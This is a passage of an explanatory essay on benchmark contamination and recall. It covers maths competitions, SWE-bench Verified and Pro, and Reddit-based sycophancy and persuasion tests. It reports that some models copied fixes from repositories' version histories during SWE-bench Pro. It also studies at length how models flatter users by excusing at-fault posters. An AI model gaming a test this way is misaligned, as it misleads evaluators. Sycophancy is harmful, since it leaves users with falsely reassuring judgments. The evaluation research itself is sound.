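LiveAoPSBench takes its test questions directly from forum threads. In *Leveraging Online Olympiad-Level Math Problems for LLMs Training and Contamination-Resistant Evaluation*, Mahdavi, Li and colleagues (2025) collected more than a million discussions from Art of Problem Solving. They used language models to pick out the mathematics questions, find answers in the replies and rewrite the solutions step by step. Threads up to December 2023 became a public training set of about 647,000 examples, and threads from January to August 2024 became a test with 3,863 questions.

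The researchers also tracked models' accuracy on questions posted over 18 months, starting in 2023. Every model was less accurate on the later questions, with drops of between 2.4% and 23.6%. Over a similar period, the questions also shared less text with Numina, a popular set of training problems released in July 2024. About 13.2% of the questions from early 2023 shared a run of ten words with it, compared with 6.9% of those from May to August 2024.

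Contamination would produce this pattern, but the decline in overlap would lower a model's score by at most 6.4 percentage points, even if the model solved every overlapping question by recall and would otherwise have failed them all. Any larger fall must have another cause. The models could have seen the questions in other training data, since Numina is only one source and some of them may not have trained on it.

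The newer questions might also have been harder. Forum users post whatever they are working on, and the researchers had no human scores to compare the difficulty of different months. Errors in the reference answers could also have affected the scores. When graduate students checked a tenth of the 2024 test, they marked 92% of the answers correct, 5% wrong and 3% as having no definite answer. They didn't check the 2023 questions, so the error rate could differ between the two years.

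Another experiment with the same data shows that a model can learn general skills from a forum. Training on threads from before 2024 raised the score of Mathstral 7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, from 15.4% to 23.6% on questions from 2024, and that of DeepSeekMath 7B from 11.7% to 19.0%. Some of the newer posts may repeat old problems, but most of the gain probably isn't inflation and came from learning methods or how to write out a solution.

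LiveAoPSBench is the weakest evidence of inflation among the mathematics cases. The decline in scores is consistent across models, but without a measure of difficulty nobody can tell how much of it is due to recall. Mahdavi and colleagues planned to update the benchmark regularly, but Balunovic and colleagues later found that it had no problems from 2025 and so couldn't be used for recent models.

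### AIME 2024: a comparison with human scores

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a competition for strong high-school students, and its problems appear on Art of Problem Solving soon after the exam. Thousands of people take it each year, and their results show whether one year was harder than another. LiveAoPSBench lacks this way of comparing difficulty over time.

Balunovic and colleagues used this to compare models' scores on AIME 2024 with their scores on AIME 2025. Suppose that the students who beat 90% of the field scored 50% in 2025 and 55% in 2024. A model that scores 50% on the 2025 exam should then score about 55% on the 2024 exam. If it scores 70%, that is 15 points more than expected.

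Many models scored 10 to 20 points more than expected on AIME 2024. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, scored about 40 points more. On another competition, the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), the differences between the two years were much smaller. Balunovic and colleagues think this is because HMMT is less well known and so less likely to be in training data.

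An AIME year has only 30 questions, so a ten-point difference in one model is three questions and could be chance. The fact that many models deviated in the same direction is stronger evidence, but they all answered the same questions, so they would all have gained together if the 2024 exam happened to suit language models better than it suited students. The results on HMMT, a different exam, weaken this explanation only slightly. Neither chance nor questions that suit language models are likely to account for QwQ-32B-Preview's 40 points, or twelve questions.

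Developers may also have used AIME 2024 to choose between versions of a model or to adjust its training settings. Balunovic and colleagues count this as contamination too. It raises the score without the model having memorised any answers, so the excess isn't purely a measure of recall.

Other methods support the same conclusion. Xu and colleagues found AIME 2024 questions in web crawls, and Qwen2.5 models could fill in missing parts of the exam in the completion tests described earlier. All of this is strong evidence that many models had inflated scores on AIME 2024, typically by three to six questions.

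Those scores are now of historical interest, and scores on AIME 2025 are becoming so too, since newer models may have trained on that exam. By May 2026, MathArena's list of benchmarks had moved on to AIME 2026 and Apex, a selection of very hard problems from 2025 competitions, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026). Inflation could also add little to the leading models' scores on AIME 2025, since GPT-5 had already scored 95%.

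### The new exam question that was already on Quora

A new exam can contain questions that have been asked before. The first problem of AIME 2025 asks for the sum of all bases b greater than 9 in which the number written as 17 divides the number written as 97. In base b, these numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7. Someone had already asked on Quora, a general question-and-answer site, in which bases b + 7 divides 9b + 7.

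The solution is the same for both. Since

9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56,

b + 7 has to divide 56. For b greater than 9, this leaves b = 21 and b = 49, so the answer to the exam question is 70. The Quora question is a semantic duplicate, which a search for matching runs of words would probably miss.

Balunovic and colleagues searched for other such cases with OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web. They list eight AIME 2025 problems with a similar question online, including two that a reader reported. Six of the similar questions were on Stack Exchange's mathematics site, one on Quora and one on a tutoring site. They found only one similar question for HMMT 2025, on a Stack Exchange site for puzzles.

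They concluded that the eight questions were mostly easier ones and didn't affect the overall results. This is convincing for the leading models, which would have solved those questions anyway, but less certain for weak models. Eight questions are 27% of the exam, and the smallest model tested, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 20%. Nobody has shown that its score came from training on these pages. GPT-4o, which probably trained on much of the same web text, scored only 12%, so having such pages in the training data isn't enough for a high score.

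If the similar questions helped, they raised scores on the 2025 exam, which was the clean comparison for 2024. The true inflation on AIME 2024 would then be slightly larger than the estimate.

### SWE-bench Verified: public bug reports and public fixes

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks taken from GitHub issues, which are public threads where people report bugs in a software project or ask for changes. For each issue, a developer later submitted a fix along with tests to check it. The benchmark gives a model the issue and the code from before the fix, then runs the tests on the model's solution.

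OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an earlier benchmark and removed unsuitable ones. It became a standard test for new models. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI said it was abandoning the benchmark because of faulty tests and contamination. Faulty tests mostly lower scores by rejecting good solutions, while contamination raises them.

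OpenAI had engineers examine 138 tasks that its o3 model had often failed, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that wasn't in the issue, and others checked for changes that the issue didn't include. These 82 or so tasks are about 16% of the benchmark. If they were all impossible, a model that hadn't memorized the answers could score at most 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

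The evidence of contamination came from a separate experiment. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns per task to see what they remembered. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or fixes:

- GPT-5.2 received a fragment of an issue about logging in without a username, and wrote the condition that the developers had added.
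- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that a fix in an astronomy package had changed, and quoted a comment from the code word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash received only the identifier of a task and gave details of the issue along with the corrected lines of code.

GPT-5 had the right fixes and might have revealed them in its questions, so OpenAI had another model check the transcripts for this, and people reviewed the published examples. The Gemini example is especially convincing because the prompt contained so little information. But OpenAI didn't report the share of tasks that each model had memorized, and it didn't estimate how much the scores were inflated.

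Recall helps most when a test has a hidden requirement. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter named "edit_only", which the issue didn't clearly specify. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django, the web framework in question, had added this parameter around version 4.1. If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 tasks only because of such knowledge, that knowledge added 6.2 points to its score. But it might have learned about the parameter from Django's release notes rather than the thread, and experienced Django programmers might know it too.

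Some SWE-bench issues contain the solution. Aleithan and colleagues (2024), cited in *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), found that for about a third of successful fixes, the solution was in the issue or its comments. This also raises the score, but it isn't contamination of the training data, because the model can read the solution in the question and doesn't need to remember it.

### How large was the inflation on SWE-bench Verified?

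The best estimate so far comes from Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. To make the software projects harder for a model to recognise, they reworded the issues, reordered functions, rewrote some of the code and renamed files and functions. Django's "QuerySet", for example, might become "LedgerSuite". After changing the code, they ran the tests to check that it still worked and still had the same bug.

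The disguise lowered the scores of four models by between 6.0 and 14.4 points. To check whether this was only because the disguised code was harder to understand, the researchers used the same disguise on tasks from March 2026, which were newer than the models. Scores on those tasks didn't fall, although the models needed more steps.

This is a good control, but it may not separate memory of a fix from general knowledge of a famous project. Training on a lot of Django code helps a model locate bugs in Django, and that ability is useful to anyone who works with Django. If the newer tasks came from less famous projects, the models had less of this general knowledge to use.

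Chen and colleagues also tested memory directly by revealing each issue bit by bit, without showing the code. Each model recalled details of the actual fix or its tests for more than 18% of the tasks. Suppose a model recalls 18% of the fixes and could have solved 60% of those tasks anyway. The inflation formula then gives

0.18 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.072,

or about 7 points, which is within the range that the disguise produced. The 60% is only an assumption, but the two results fit together.

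*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) classified a task as contaminated if the model appeared to have trained on the project and the project's code still contained the fix at the training cutoff. Removing these tasks lowered the success rates of the ten leading entries by more than 20% on tasks that take a person one to four hours. This is a relative figure, so a score of 50% would fall below 40%.

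The score may have fallen partly because the remaining tasks are harder. In those tasks, developers had removed or rewritten the fix by the cutoff, which could be more common in complicated parts of a program. Comparing only tasks that take similar amounts of time reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it.

Wu and colleagues also report that the effect shrank from 40% in 2023 to 5% in 2025. They attribute this to newer models being better at solving unfamiliar tasks, which seems plausible because a stronger model has less to gain from recall. But their method can't detect an advantage that a model has on both groups of tasks, such as familiarity with the project. This may be why Chen and colleagues still found a substantial effect in newer models.

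The evidence is very strong that models had seen the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and fairly strong that this inflated their scores by several points. The scores are best treated as a record of progress up to early 2026, not as a comparison of current models. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark independently, now labels it "Flawed".

### What happened to the recommended successor?

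When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks from public and private projects. OpenAI had also tested models for contamination on SWE-bench Pro. It found fewer and milder signs than on Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after five months. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) dates the withdrawal to July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review with human supervision found 200 such tasks, and a panel of engineers found 249. OpenAI named no replacement and called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models.

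This decision was about faulty tasks, not contamination. Some tests were again too strict, while others were so lenient that incomplete solutions passed. An independent audit of 100 random tasks, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that lenient tests were the most common problem. Lenient tests inflate scores even if a model has never seen the tasks.

The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model could score above 70%, so models must be passing some of the broken ones. Lenient tests explain part of this. Recall of hidden requirements might explain another part, but OpenAI doesn't say how much.

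SWE-bench Pro also shows signs of recall. Ganhotra points out that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, a note beside its score on the benchmark mentioned evidence of memorisation. Anthropic's notes for Claude Opus 4.7 say its checks flagged some problems in SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and a multilingual version. Neither note, as Ganhotra quotes it, says how much memorisation added to the score.

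Some models also found solutions during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied fixes from the projects' version histories. Testers can prevent this by removing the later history from the code they give the model, but the model still keeps what it learned in training.

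## What happens when the reference answer is a crowd's opinion?

To test a model against a crowd verdict from r/AmItheAsshole, researchers have to reduce hundreds of comments to one label. Their choice of label affects what the test measures and how easily a model could have memorised the answer.

### One post, three possible labels

The comment with the highest score (upvotes minus downvotes) determines the forum's official verdict, according to *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025). A bot labels the post with this verdict, and Reddit calls the label "flair". Researchers can use the flair, look up the top comment themselves, or count the verdicts in all the comments.

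These labels can differ. Suppose 100 people comment on the post about the roommate and the cat food box, 55 writing YTA and 45 NTA. After 18 hours, an NTA comment has the most votes, so the post gets the NTA flair. A week later, a YTA comment has overtaken it. A researcher who uses the flair will then record that the poster was not at fault, one who uses the top comment will record that the poster was at fault, and one who counts verdicts will record that 55% of commenters blamed the poster.

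Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, counted 54,827 verdicts on 135 posts. They combined YTA with ESH, since both blame the poster, and NTA with NAH, since neither does. The size of the minority measures how divided the crowd was, from 0% to an even split, which a single label doesn't show. A share of votes is also harder to memorise than the top comment's label, because a model can get that label from one popular comment, while no comment in the thread states the share.

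Chen, Shin and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 2,159 people each judged two of these dilemmas. Among those who then saw how Reddit had split, 15.9% of judgments weakened, meaning that the person changed sides or became less confident. Among those who didn't see the split, 5.3% of judgments weakened. Reddit users can usually read earlier comments before writing their own, so a lopsided verdict may partly reflect people following each other.

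Models disagree about these posts too. In one example from Sachdeva and van Nuenen, a woman refuses to go into a shop to buy emergency contraception for her socially anxious sister. Reddit blamed the woman who refused. Of seven models, two agreed with Reddit, two cleared her, two blamed nobody and one blamed both sisters. Any of these answers is defensible, so a model that disagrees with the label isn't necessarily wrong.

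### How ELEPHANT uses the verdicts

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Researchers often measure it by checking whether a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. That doesn't work for personal disputes, which have no correct answer, so *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used the crowd's verdict instead. Its test, ELEPHANT, counted a response as sycophantic if the crowd blamed the poster and the model didn't.

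The first version contained 2,000 posts in which the crowd had judged the poster at fault and 2,000 in which it had not. The posts came from earlier public collections, including O'Brien's, and the researchers fetched the top comment on each post to use as the label. They tested eight models in two ways. In one, the model could write only "YTA" or "NTA". In the other, it answered freely, and GPT-4o judged the answer, counting any hint that the poster had done wrong as blame. The second method therefore tends to underestimate how often models excuse people.

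| Model | At-fault posters excused, one-word answer | At-fault posters excused, free answer | Cleared posters blamed, one-word answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 65% | 38% | 21% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 56% | 34% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45% | 46% | 15% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 49% | 14% |
| Mistral 7B | 37% | 40% | 44% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 34% | 49% | 38% |
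| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 26% | 47% |
| Average | 44% | 40% | 25% |

The headline figure, that models excused 42% of at-fault posters, is the average of the two methods' results. Gemini excused the fewest people, but the last column shows that it also blamed nearly half of those the crowd had cleared, so its low score may mean it was harsh rather than better at judging.

A model can also disagree with Reddit because it has different moral standards. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) address this in the latest version of *ELEPHANT* by testing both sides of a dispute. They took posts whose writers the crowd had cleared and had GPT-4o retell each story from the point of view of the person in the wrong, producing 1,591 pairs. A model that answers "NTA" to both versions is siding with whoever tells the story. Eleven models did so for 48% of the pairs on average.

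The rates for individual models need careful interpretation. Claude cleared both sides in only 15% of the pairs, but in 51% it failed to give a usable verdict on at least one version. Among the remaining pairs, the rate was about 31%. A model may also be reasonable to clear a wrongdoer if the rewritten post leaves out what that person did. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a student project by Wang (2026), found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details, and that using only faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points.

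Neither the rewriting nor the larger set of models addresses contamination. The 2026 version does not test whether the models had seen the posts or their verdicts, although it mentions that Reddit is a common source of training data.

### The old posts are still in use

Researchers still use these posts. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (November 2026) samples 1,000 at-fault posts and 1,000 pairs from ELEPHANT to compare the answers people get in a chatbot's ordinary interface with those developers get through its API. If the same model answers in both places, recall should affect both scores about equally and mostly cancel out. It would not cancel out if only one interface could search the web, or if the comparison were between different models.

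Another old source is Scruples, a corpus that Lourie, Le Bras and Choi published in 2021. It contains about 32,000 anecdotes from r/AmItheAsshole with about 625,000 judgments from the comments, and 10,000 pairs of actions for people to compare. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), also from November, uses prompts from the dilemma part of Scruples in a 1,500-item sycophancy test.

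That test checks whether the model changes its ethical judgment to match a view the user has stated. It compares the model's own answers with each other, so scoring them doesn't require a crowd verdict. Recall could still matter, because a model that remembers the crowd's verdict might be less likely to change its judgment.

### How recall could hide sycophancy

Contamination of ELEPHANT's at-fault posts could make a model look less sycophantic than it is, just as contamination of a mathematics test makes a model look more capable than it is.

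1. *The model trained on the post together with its verdict.* This is plausible, because the posts and some of the labelled collections had been public for years. But corpora built like Dolma mostly separate the two. The developers of the models in ELEPHANT haven't released the full training data, so nobody outside can check.
2. *The model still associates the verdict with the post when it takes the test.* A verdict takes no more memory than a multiple-choice answer, which the small models of Bordt and colleagues could pick up from a few copies but tended to forget with further training.
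3. *The memory changes the answer.* This is the least certain premise. Post-training teaches models to be supportive, and that habit might prevail over a faint memory that strangers condemned the poster. A memory seems more likely to matter when the model has to answer in one word than when it writes several paragraphs of advice.
4. *The score is meant to predict how the model treats people with new problems.* Somebody who asks a chatbot about last night's argument has no Reddit verdict for it to remember. If the model blamed at-fault posters only because it remembered their verdicts, it may well excuse this person.

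If all four hold, the measured rate is too low. Let *s* be the share of at-fault posters whom the model would excuse without recall, and *k* the share of posts whose verdicts it recalls. If it always follows a recalled verdict, the measured rate is

s × (1 − k).

Suppose a model would excuse 50% of at-fault posters if it recalled no verdicts, but it recalls the verdict on one fifth of the posts. Out of 2,000 at-fault posters, it would have excused 1,000. It recalls 400 verdicts, about 200 of them for posters it would have excused, so it excuses only 800 and its measured rate is 40%. The inflation formula applies here too. Recall raises the model's accuracy from 50% to 60%, which makes the model appear less sycophantic than it is.

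The effect is smaller if the model sometimes ignores what it recalls. If it follows the memory only half the time, the measured rate is 45%. The effect is also smaller if the posts it remembers are mostly outrageous cases that it would have condemned anyway. Suppose it would excuse only 20% of the posters whose verdicts it remembers and 57.5% of the others, which still makes 50% overall. The measured rate would then be 46%.

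These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured *k* for ELEPHANT. If *k* were 0.20 for the average model in the first version, the reported 42% would correspond to a true rate of 52.5%. If *k* were 0.02, the true rate would be about 43%, so contamination would have little effect on the result.

In the paired version, memorisation can raise or lower the sycophancy score. A model that has memorised the original verdict is more likely to clear the original poster. If it also recognises the rewritten story, it is less likely to clear the new narrator, whom the original verdict blamed, and so less likely to clear both sides. If it doesn't recognise the rewrite, only its verdict on the original changes, which makes it more likely to clear both sides and would exaggerate its sycophancy.

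The published results limit how large this exaggeration could be. GPT-4o cleared 96% of the original posters, 42% of the rewritten ones, and both in 40% of pairs. If it had cleared every original poster, the rate for clearing both could have reached only 42%. Gemini cleared 56% of the original posters, 31% of the rewritten ones, and both in 15% of pairs, so its rate could have risen to 31%.

### What else could a model learn from the forum?

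A model might learn only that the crowd usually clears people. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work showing that NTA ("not the asshole") verdicts are disproportionately common on the forum. Assuming innocence is a sensible way to predict Reddit's verdict on a random post, but ELEPHANT's first version contains equal numbers of guilty and innocent posters.

Suppose the details of a story are twice as likely to come from an at-fault poster as from an innocent one. If a model starts with a 50% probability that the poster is at fault, these details should raise it to 67%. If it starts from a base rate of three quarters innocent, the odds of fault rise from 1:3 to 2:3, a probability of only 40%, so it answers "NTA". In this case, training on the forum makes the model look more sycophantic.

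Some of the results fit this explanation. In the balanced test, GPT-4o cleared about 74% of posters when it answered in one word, while a model that matched the crowd would have cleared 50%. A sycophantic model would do the same as GPT-4o, so that result fits both explanations. The pairs don't distinguish them either, because a model that predicts most narrators on this forum are innocent will tend to clear both sides.

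When Cheng and colleagues rewrote the posts in the third person, the share of pairs in which models cleared both sides rose from 48% to 54% on average, and from 22% to 36% for GPT-5. A model has less reason to flatter somebody who isn't there, so this suggests that at least some of the clearing isn't flattery. The evidence is far from conclusive, because some models kept replying to the narrator as "you", apparently assuming that the user was the person in the story.

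The researchers also built pairs from NormAd, a collection of stories about etiquette in 75 countries, and asked models questions such as "Am I right?" instead of requesting a Reddit verdict. On average, the models sided with both people in about 34% of cases. DeepSeek-V3's rate fell from 65% on the Reddit pairs to 11%, while GPT-4o's rose from 40% to 50%. A habit of writing "NTA" could explain DeepSeek's drop, but so could the different stories and questions.

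A model might also adopt Reddit's standards without memorizing any particular post, and so match the crowd on new posts too. It might still flatter a user whose dispute involves customs that Reddit rarely discusses. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit's judgments lean towards Western, and especially American, norms.

There is some evidence that models pick up such general patterns. In the first version of ELEPHANT, models were more likely to excuse at-fault posters who mentioned a husband or boyfriend than those who mentioned a wife or girlfriend. The crowd's verdicts lean the same way, but the models exaggerated the difference. A general association between certain words and innocence would produce these errors, whereas memory of individual verdicts would not, because the crowd had judged every one of these posters at fault.

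### Does sycophancy change during training?

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested the common belief that sycophancy comes from preference training, in which developers train a model towards the answers that people or other models prefer. They ran ELEPHANT on three small open models at successive stages of training. The table gives their combined score, where higher means more sycophantic.

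| Model | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

The pretrained models scored lowest. Most of the increase came during supervised fine-tuning, and preference training added little. This is good evidence about these three models, though the researchers point out that larger ones may behave differently. Much of the fine-tuning data also came from other models that had already been through preference training.

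The pattern may simply arise because a pretrained model hasn't yet been trained to respond like an assistant. It would also fit a more complicated explanation, that models retain Reddit's harsh verdicts from pretraining until fine-tuning makes their answers kinder. The combined score averages four rates, such as how often a model's answers comfort the user or give vague advice. Only one of the four comes from r/AmItheAsshole posts, and it measures comforting language, not the verdict. A model could have memorized the crowd's condemnation of somebody and still begin its answer with "I understand how you feel".

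Another observation by Yang and colleagues favours a general influence over recall. They identified a direction in each model's internal activity that goes with agreeing with the user, then measured how strongly different training texts activate it. The Reddit replies in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset activated it less than the models' fine-tuning and preference data did. Training on a lot of Reddit text might therefore make a model blunter with everyone, including people whose posts weren't in its training data. This check was preliminary, and the researchers didn't test the idea by training a model on the Reddit replies.

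They report no check for contamination in their main text either. But the training data of SmolLM3 and OLMo 3 is public, so somebody could search it for the ELEPHANT posts and their verdicts. Tülu 3 starts from one of Meta's Llama models, whose pretraining data isn't public and so can't be searched this way.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The explanations predict different errors if the test includes both posters the crowd cleared and posts that are certainly not in the training data.

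| What the model learned | At-fault posters excused | Cleared posters blamed | Does the effect appear on unseen posts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on particular posts | Less often | Less often | No |
| That the crowd clears most people | More often | Less often | Yes |
| The crowd's moral standards | Less often | Less often | Yes |

ELEPHANT's first version could show whether a model has learned to expect innocence, because it reports both how often the model clears posters the crowd blamed and how often it blames posters the crowd cleared. It can't separate remembered verdicts from learned standards, because it has no posts that the model hasn't seen. The 2026 version keeps the at-fault posts for measuring tone but uses the pairs to test verdicts.

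If a model's training corpus is open, a researcher could divide the at-fault posts into those that appear in it with their verdict, those that appear without it and those that don't appear. If the model excuses fewer people only in the group with verdicts, it is probably recalling the verdicts. The groups would have to be similar in topic, date and severity, because people repost the most outrageous stories, and models would condemn the people in those even without having seen the verdict.

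An experiment with planted verdicts would give a clearer answer. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same posts, which it hasn't seen before, with verdicts blaming the poster in one copy's training data and the opposite verdicts in the other's. If each copy then repeated its planted verdicts, only memory could explain the difference, because the stories would be identical. Singh's LeakScale used the same principle with arbitrary database values. The researchers would also have to put both copies through ordinary post-training before testing them, to find out whether the memory survives it.

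Asking the model directly how Reddit ruled would be an easier but weaker check, because a correct answer might be a guess. But if a model usually names the crowd's verdict correctly and still tells the user that they did nothing wrong, that would be evidence against the third premise, because the model would be reassuring the user despite being able to recall or infer the verdict.

### Human replies as the standard of comparison

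Some tests, such as ELEPHANT when it measures tone, compare a model's reply with a person's reply instead of with a verdict. The 2026 version of ELEPHANT scores each reply 1 if it shows the behaviour being measured and 0 if it doesn't. It then subtracts the human score from the model's for each post and averages the differences. Top comments comforted the poster on 7% of at-fault posts, and the models did so 50 percentage points more often on average.

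A model that had memorised the top comments might imitate their harsh tone and reduce the gap. If it matched the human reply's score on a fifth of the posts, and those posts were typical of the rest, a true gap of 50 points would shrink to 40. Even without contamination, the comparison doesn't show how an average person would reply, let alone a friend, because the top comment on an at-fault post is the reply that voters liked best among those condemning the poster.

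OpenAI measured its models' persuasiveness by comparing their replies with those of users on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where posters award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. It had the models reply to posts from the forum, then asked human evaluators to rate how persuasive the models' and users' replies were. The main result it published in its system cards, the documents that describe a model's safety tests, was the probability that evaluators would rate a randomly chosen model reply above a randomly chosen human one.

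In the system cards for o1 (December 2024) and o3-mini (January 2025), OpenAI placed these models and GPT-4o between the 80th and 90th percentiles of human replies. OpenAI said it would consider a result above the 95th percentile clearly superhuman. The evaluators hadn't written the posts, so the test measured how persuasive an argument seemed to a third party, not whether it changed anybody's mind.

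Here recall would make a model look more dangerous. A model that has read the thread can reuse the argument that won the delta, or combine the best points from several replies, while each Reddit user wrote only one. Suppose a model would beat a human reply 75% of the time on new topics, but 95% of the time on threads it remembers. If it remembers a fifth of the threads, its score will be 79%. A model could also learn from thousands of these threads how to persuade people in general, which would be a real ability that should count toward its score.

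OpenAI licenses Reddit content, but it told the news site TechCrunch in January 2025 that its ChangeMyView test was unrelated to that deal. It didn't release the test, so outsiders can't check which threads were used. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, so the test results no longer had a formal role in those decisions.

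A well-known medical study, published by Ayers and colleagues in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2023, had better protection against recall. The researchers took 195 questions that were posted on r/AskDocs in October 2022 and answered by a verified doctor, and put them to ChatGPT in December 2022. Health professionals then compared the two answers to each question without being told which was which. Each question was evaluated three times.

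The evaluators preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of the 585 evaluations. They rated 78.5% of its answers as good or very good, compared with 22.1% of the doctors' answers. They rated 45.1% of its answers as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors'.

The model behind ChatGPT had a training cutoff in 2021, so it is very unlikely to have memorised these threads. It may have learned from older threads on the same forum, but that would also help it with new patients. A more serious problem is that the doctors were volunteers writing in their spare time, and their answers averaged 52 words against ChatGPT's 211. Professionals preferred ChatGPT's long answers to brief forum replies, but this doesn't show that it gives better advice than a doctor in a clinic.

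Repeating the study with the same 195 questions and a current model would remove the protection the dates gave. The threads have been public since 2022, so a newer model could have been trained on both the question and the doctor's answer. It could then repeat the doctor's advice in a longer and kinder form, and the evaluators would credit the model with the doctor's medical judgment.

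## Does rewriting a post stop the model from recognising it?

Some benchmark makers rewrite forum posts before testing models on them, hoping that a model that has memorised the thread won't recognise it. A small edit may be enough if the model has memorised only the exact wording. But if it has learned that commenters sided with the person who hid their leftovers in a cat food box, it can still use that verdict when the story is reworded.

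Researchers make five main types of change, shown here for the roommate post:

| Change | Example | Memory it can defeat | What can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface edit | "hid" becomes "put" | An exact string of words | Almost everything else |
| Paraphrase | "Someone I live with takes my food, so I disguised it as pet food" | Anything tied to the wording | The story and its verdict |
| Removing names and forum jargon | "AITA?" becomes "Am I at fault?" | Links through a title or name, and the habit of answering as the forum would | The story and its verdict |
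| Change of narrator | "A tenant hid some leftovers from a roommate" | Anything tied to the first-person telling | The story and its verdict |
| Change that alters the answer | The leftovers belonged to the roommate | The old answer, which is now wrong | Methods and general standards |

Only the last type of rewrite, which changes the correct answer, puts a model at a disadvantage for recalling the original post. After any other type, a model that still recognises the story gets the answer right. Changing the answer doesn't work well when the benchmark relies on crowd verdicts, though, because no crowd has judged the altered story.

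### Stack Overflow questions with new answers

*DS-1000* (Lai, Li and colleagues, 2022) is an early benchmark with this kind of protection. It has 1,000 data science tasks based on 451 Stack Overflow questions, and a model has to write Python code that passes a set of tests.

The DS-1000 paper first tested rewriting on numpy-100, a set of exercises whose solutions have been copied thousands of times on GitHub. It changed 20 of the exercises in two ways. A surface change kept the solution the same, for example by rewording "Create a 5x5 matrix" as "I need a matrix sized 5x5". A semantic change altered the solution, for example by asking for the minimum instead of the maximum. The table shows the percentage that OpenAI's Codex-002 solved, along with later results for the Stack Overflow tasks.

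| Tasks | Original | After surface change | Original | After semantic change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| numpy-100 | 72.5 | 50.8 | 72.5 | 23.6 |
| Stack Overflow | 53.2 | 49.8 | 47.2 | 38.2 |

The best evidence of recall in the numpy-100 experiment is that, in 36% of cases, Codex gave the old answer to a task whose answer had changed. If the tasks had merely become harder, its errors would have been more varied. However, Codex may have misread some of the tasks, and with only 20 exercises, each one counts for five percentage points.

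The drops on the Stack Overflow problems were much smaller, at 3.4 and 9.0 points. Lai and colleagues suggest that people had copied these solutions less often. Lai and colleagues also judged that their changes made the problems no harder or easier for a human programmer, but that may not be true for a model.

A model could still recall a correct solution to about 60% of DS-1000, because 451 of its tasks keep the original problem and another 152 have only surface changes. Lai and colleagues did edit the original problems to make them testable, which may disrupt word-for-word memory. DS-1000 now has a reputation for being safe from memorisation, and *Knowledge-Enhanced Program Repair for Data Science Code* (2025) uses it partly for that reason.

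### The Moral Dilemma Dataset

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) rewrote posts from r/AmItheAsshole much more heavily. They collected 22,451 posts from July to December 2024, with 684,360 comments, and kept the comments that voted NTA or YTA. They then had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini retell each post as a neutral story without the forum's language or format. They asked the same model three times whether the retelling seemed to come from r/AmItheAsshole, and kept the post only if all three answers were no. This left 7.2% of the posts, or 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments.

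Ten models judged whether the main person had behaved acceptably, each answering as many times as there were human judgments. The share of "acceptable" answers differed from the share among people by an average of 23 percentage points for OpenAI's o1, the best single model, and 34 for the worst. Pooling the answers of several models reduced the average difference to 22 points.

The models agreed closely with people when at least 90% of commenters had voted the same way. When commenters were almost evenly split, OpenAI's models were about 34 points off, and even the best models often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable". The models also gave a narrower range of reasons than people did. Their ten most common values, such as autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten.

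Russo and colleagues then prompted models with values that people tend to mention on each topic, which reduced the average difference to 8 points. They took those values from comments in the same dataset, so the method may work less well on new dilemmas.

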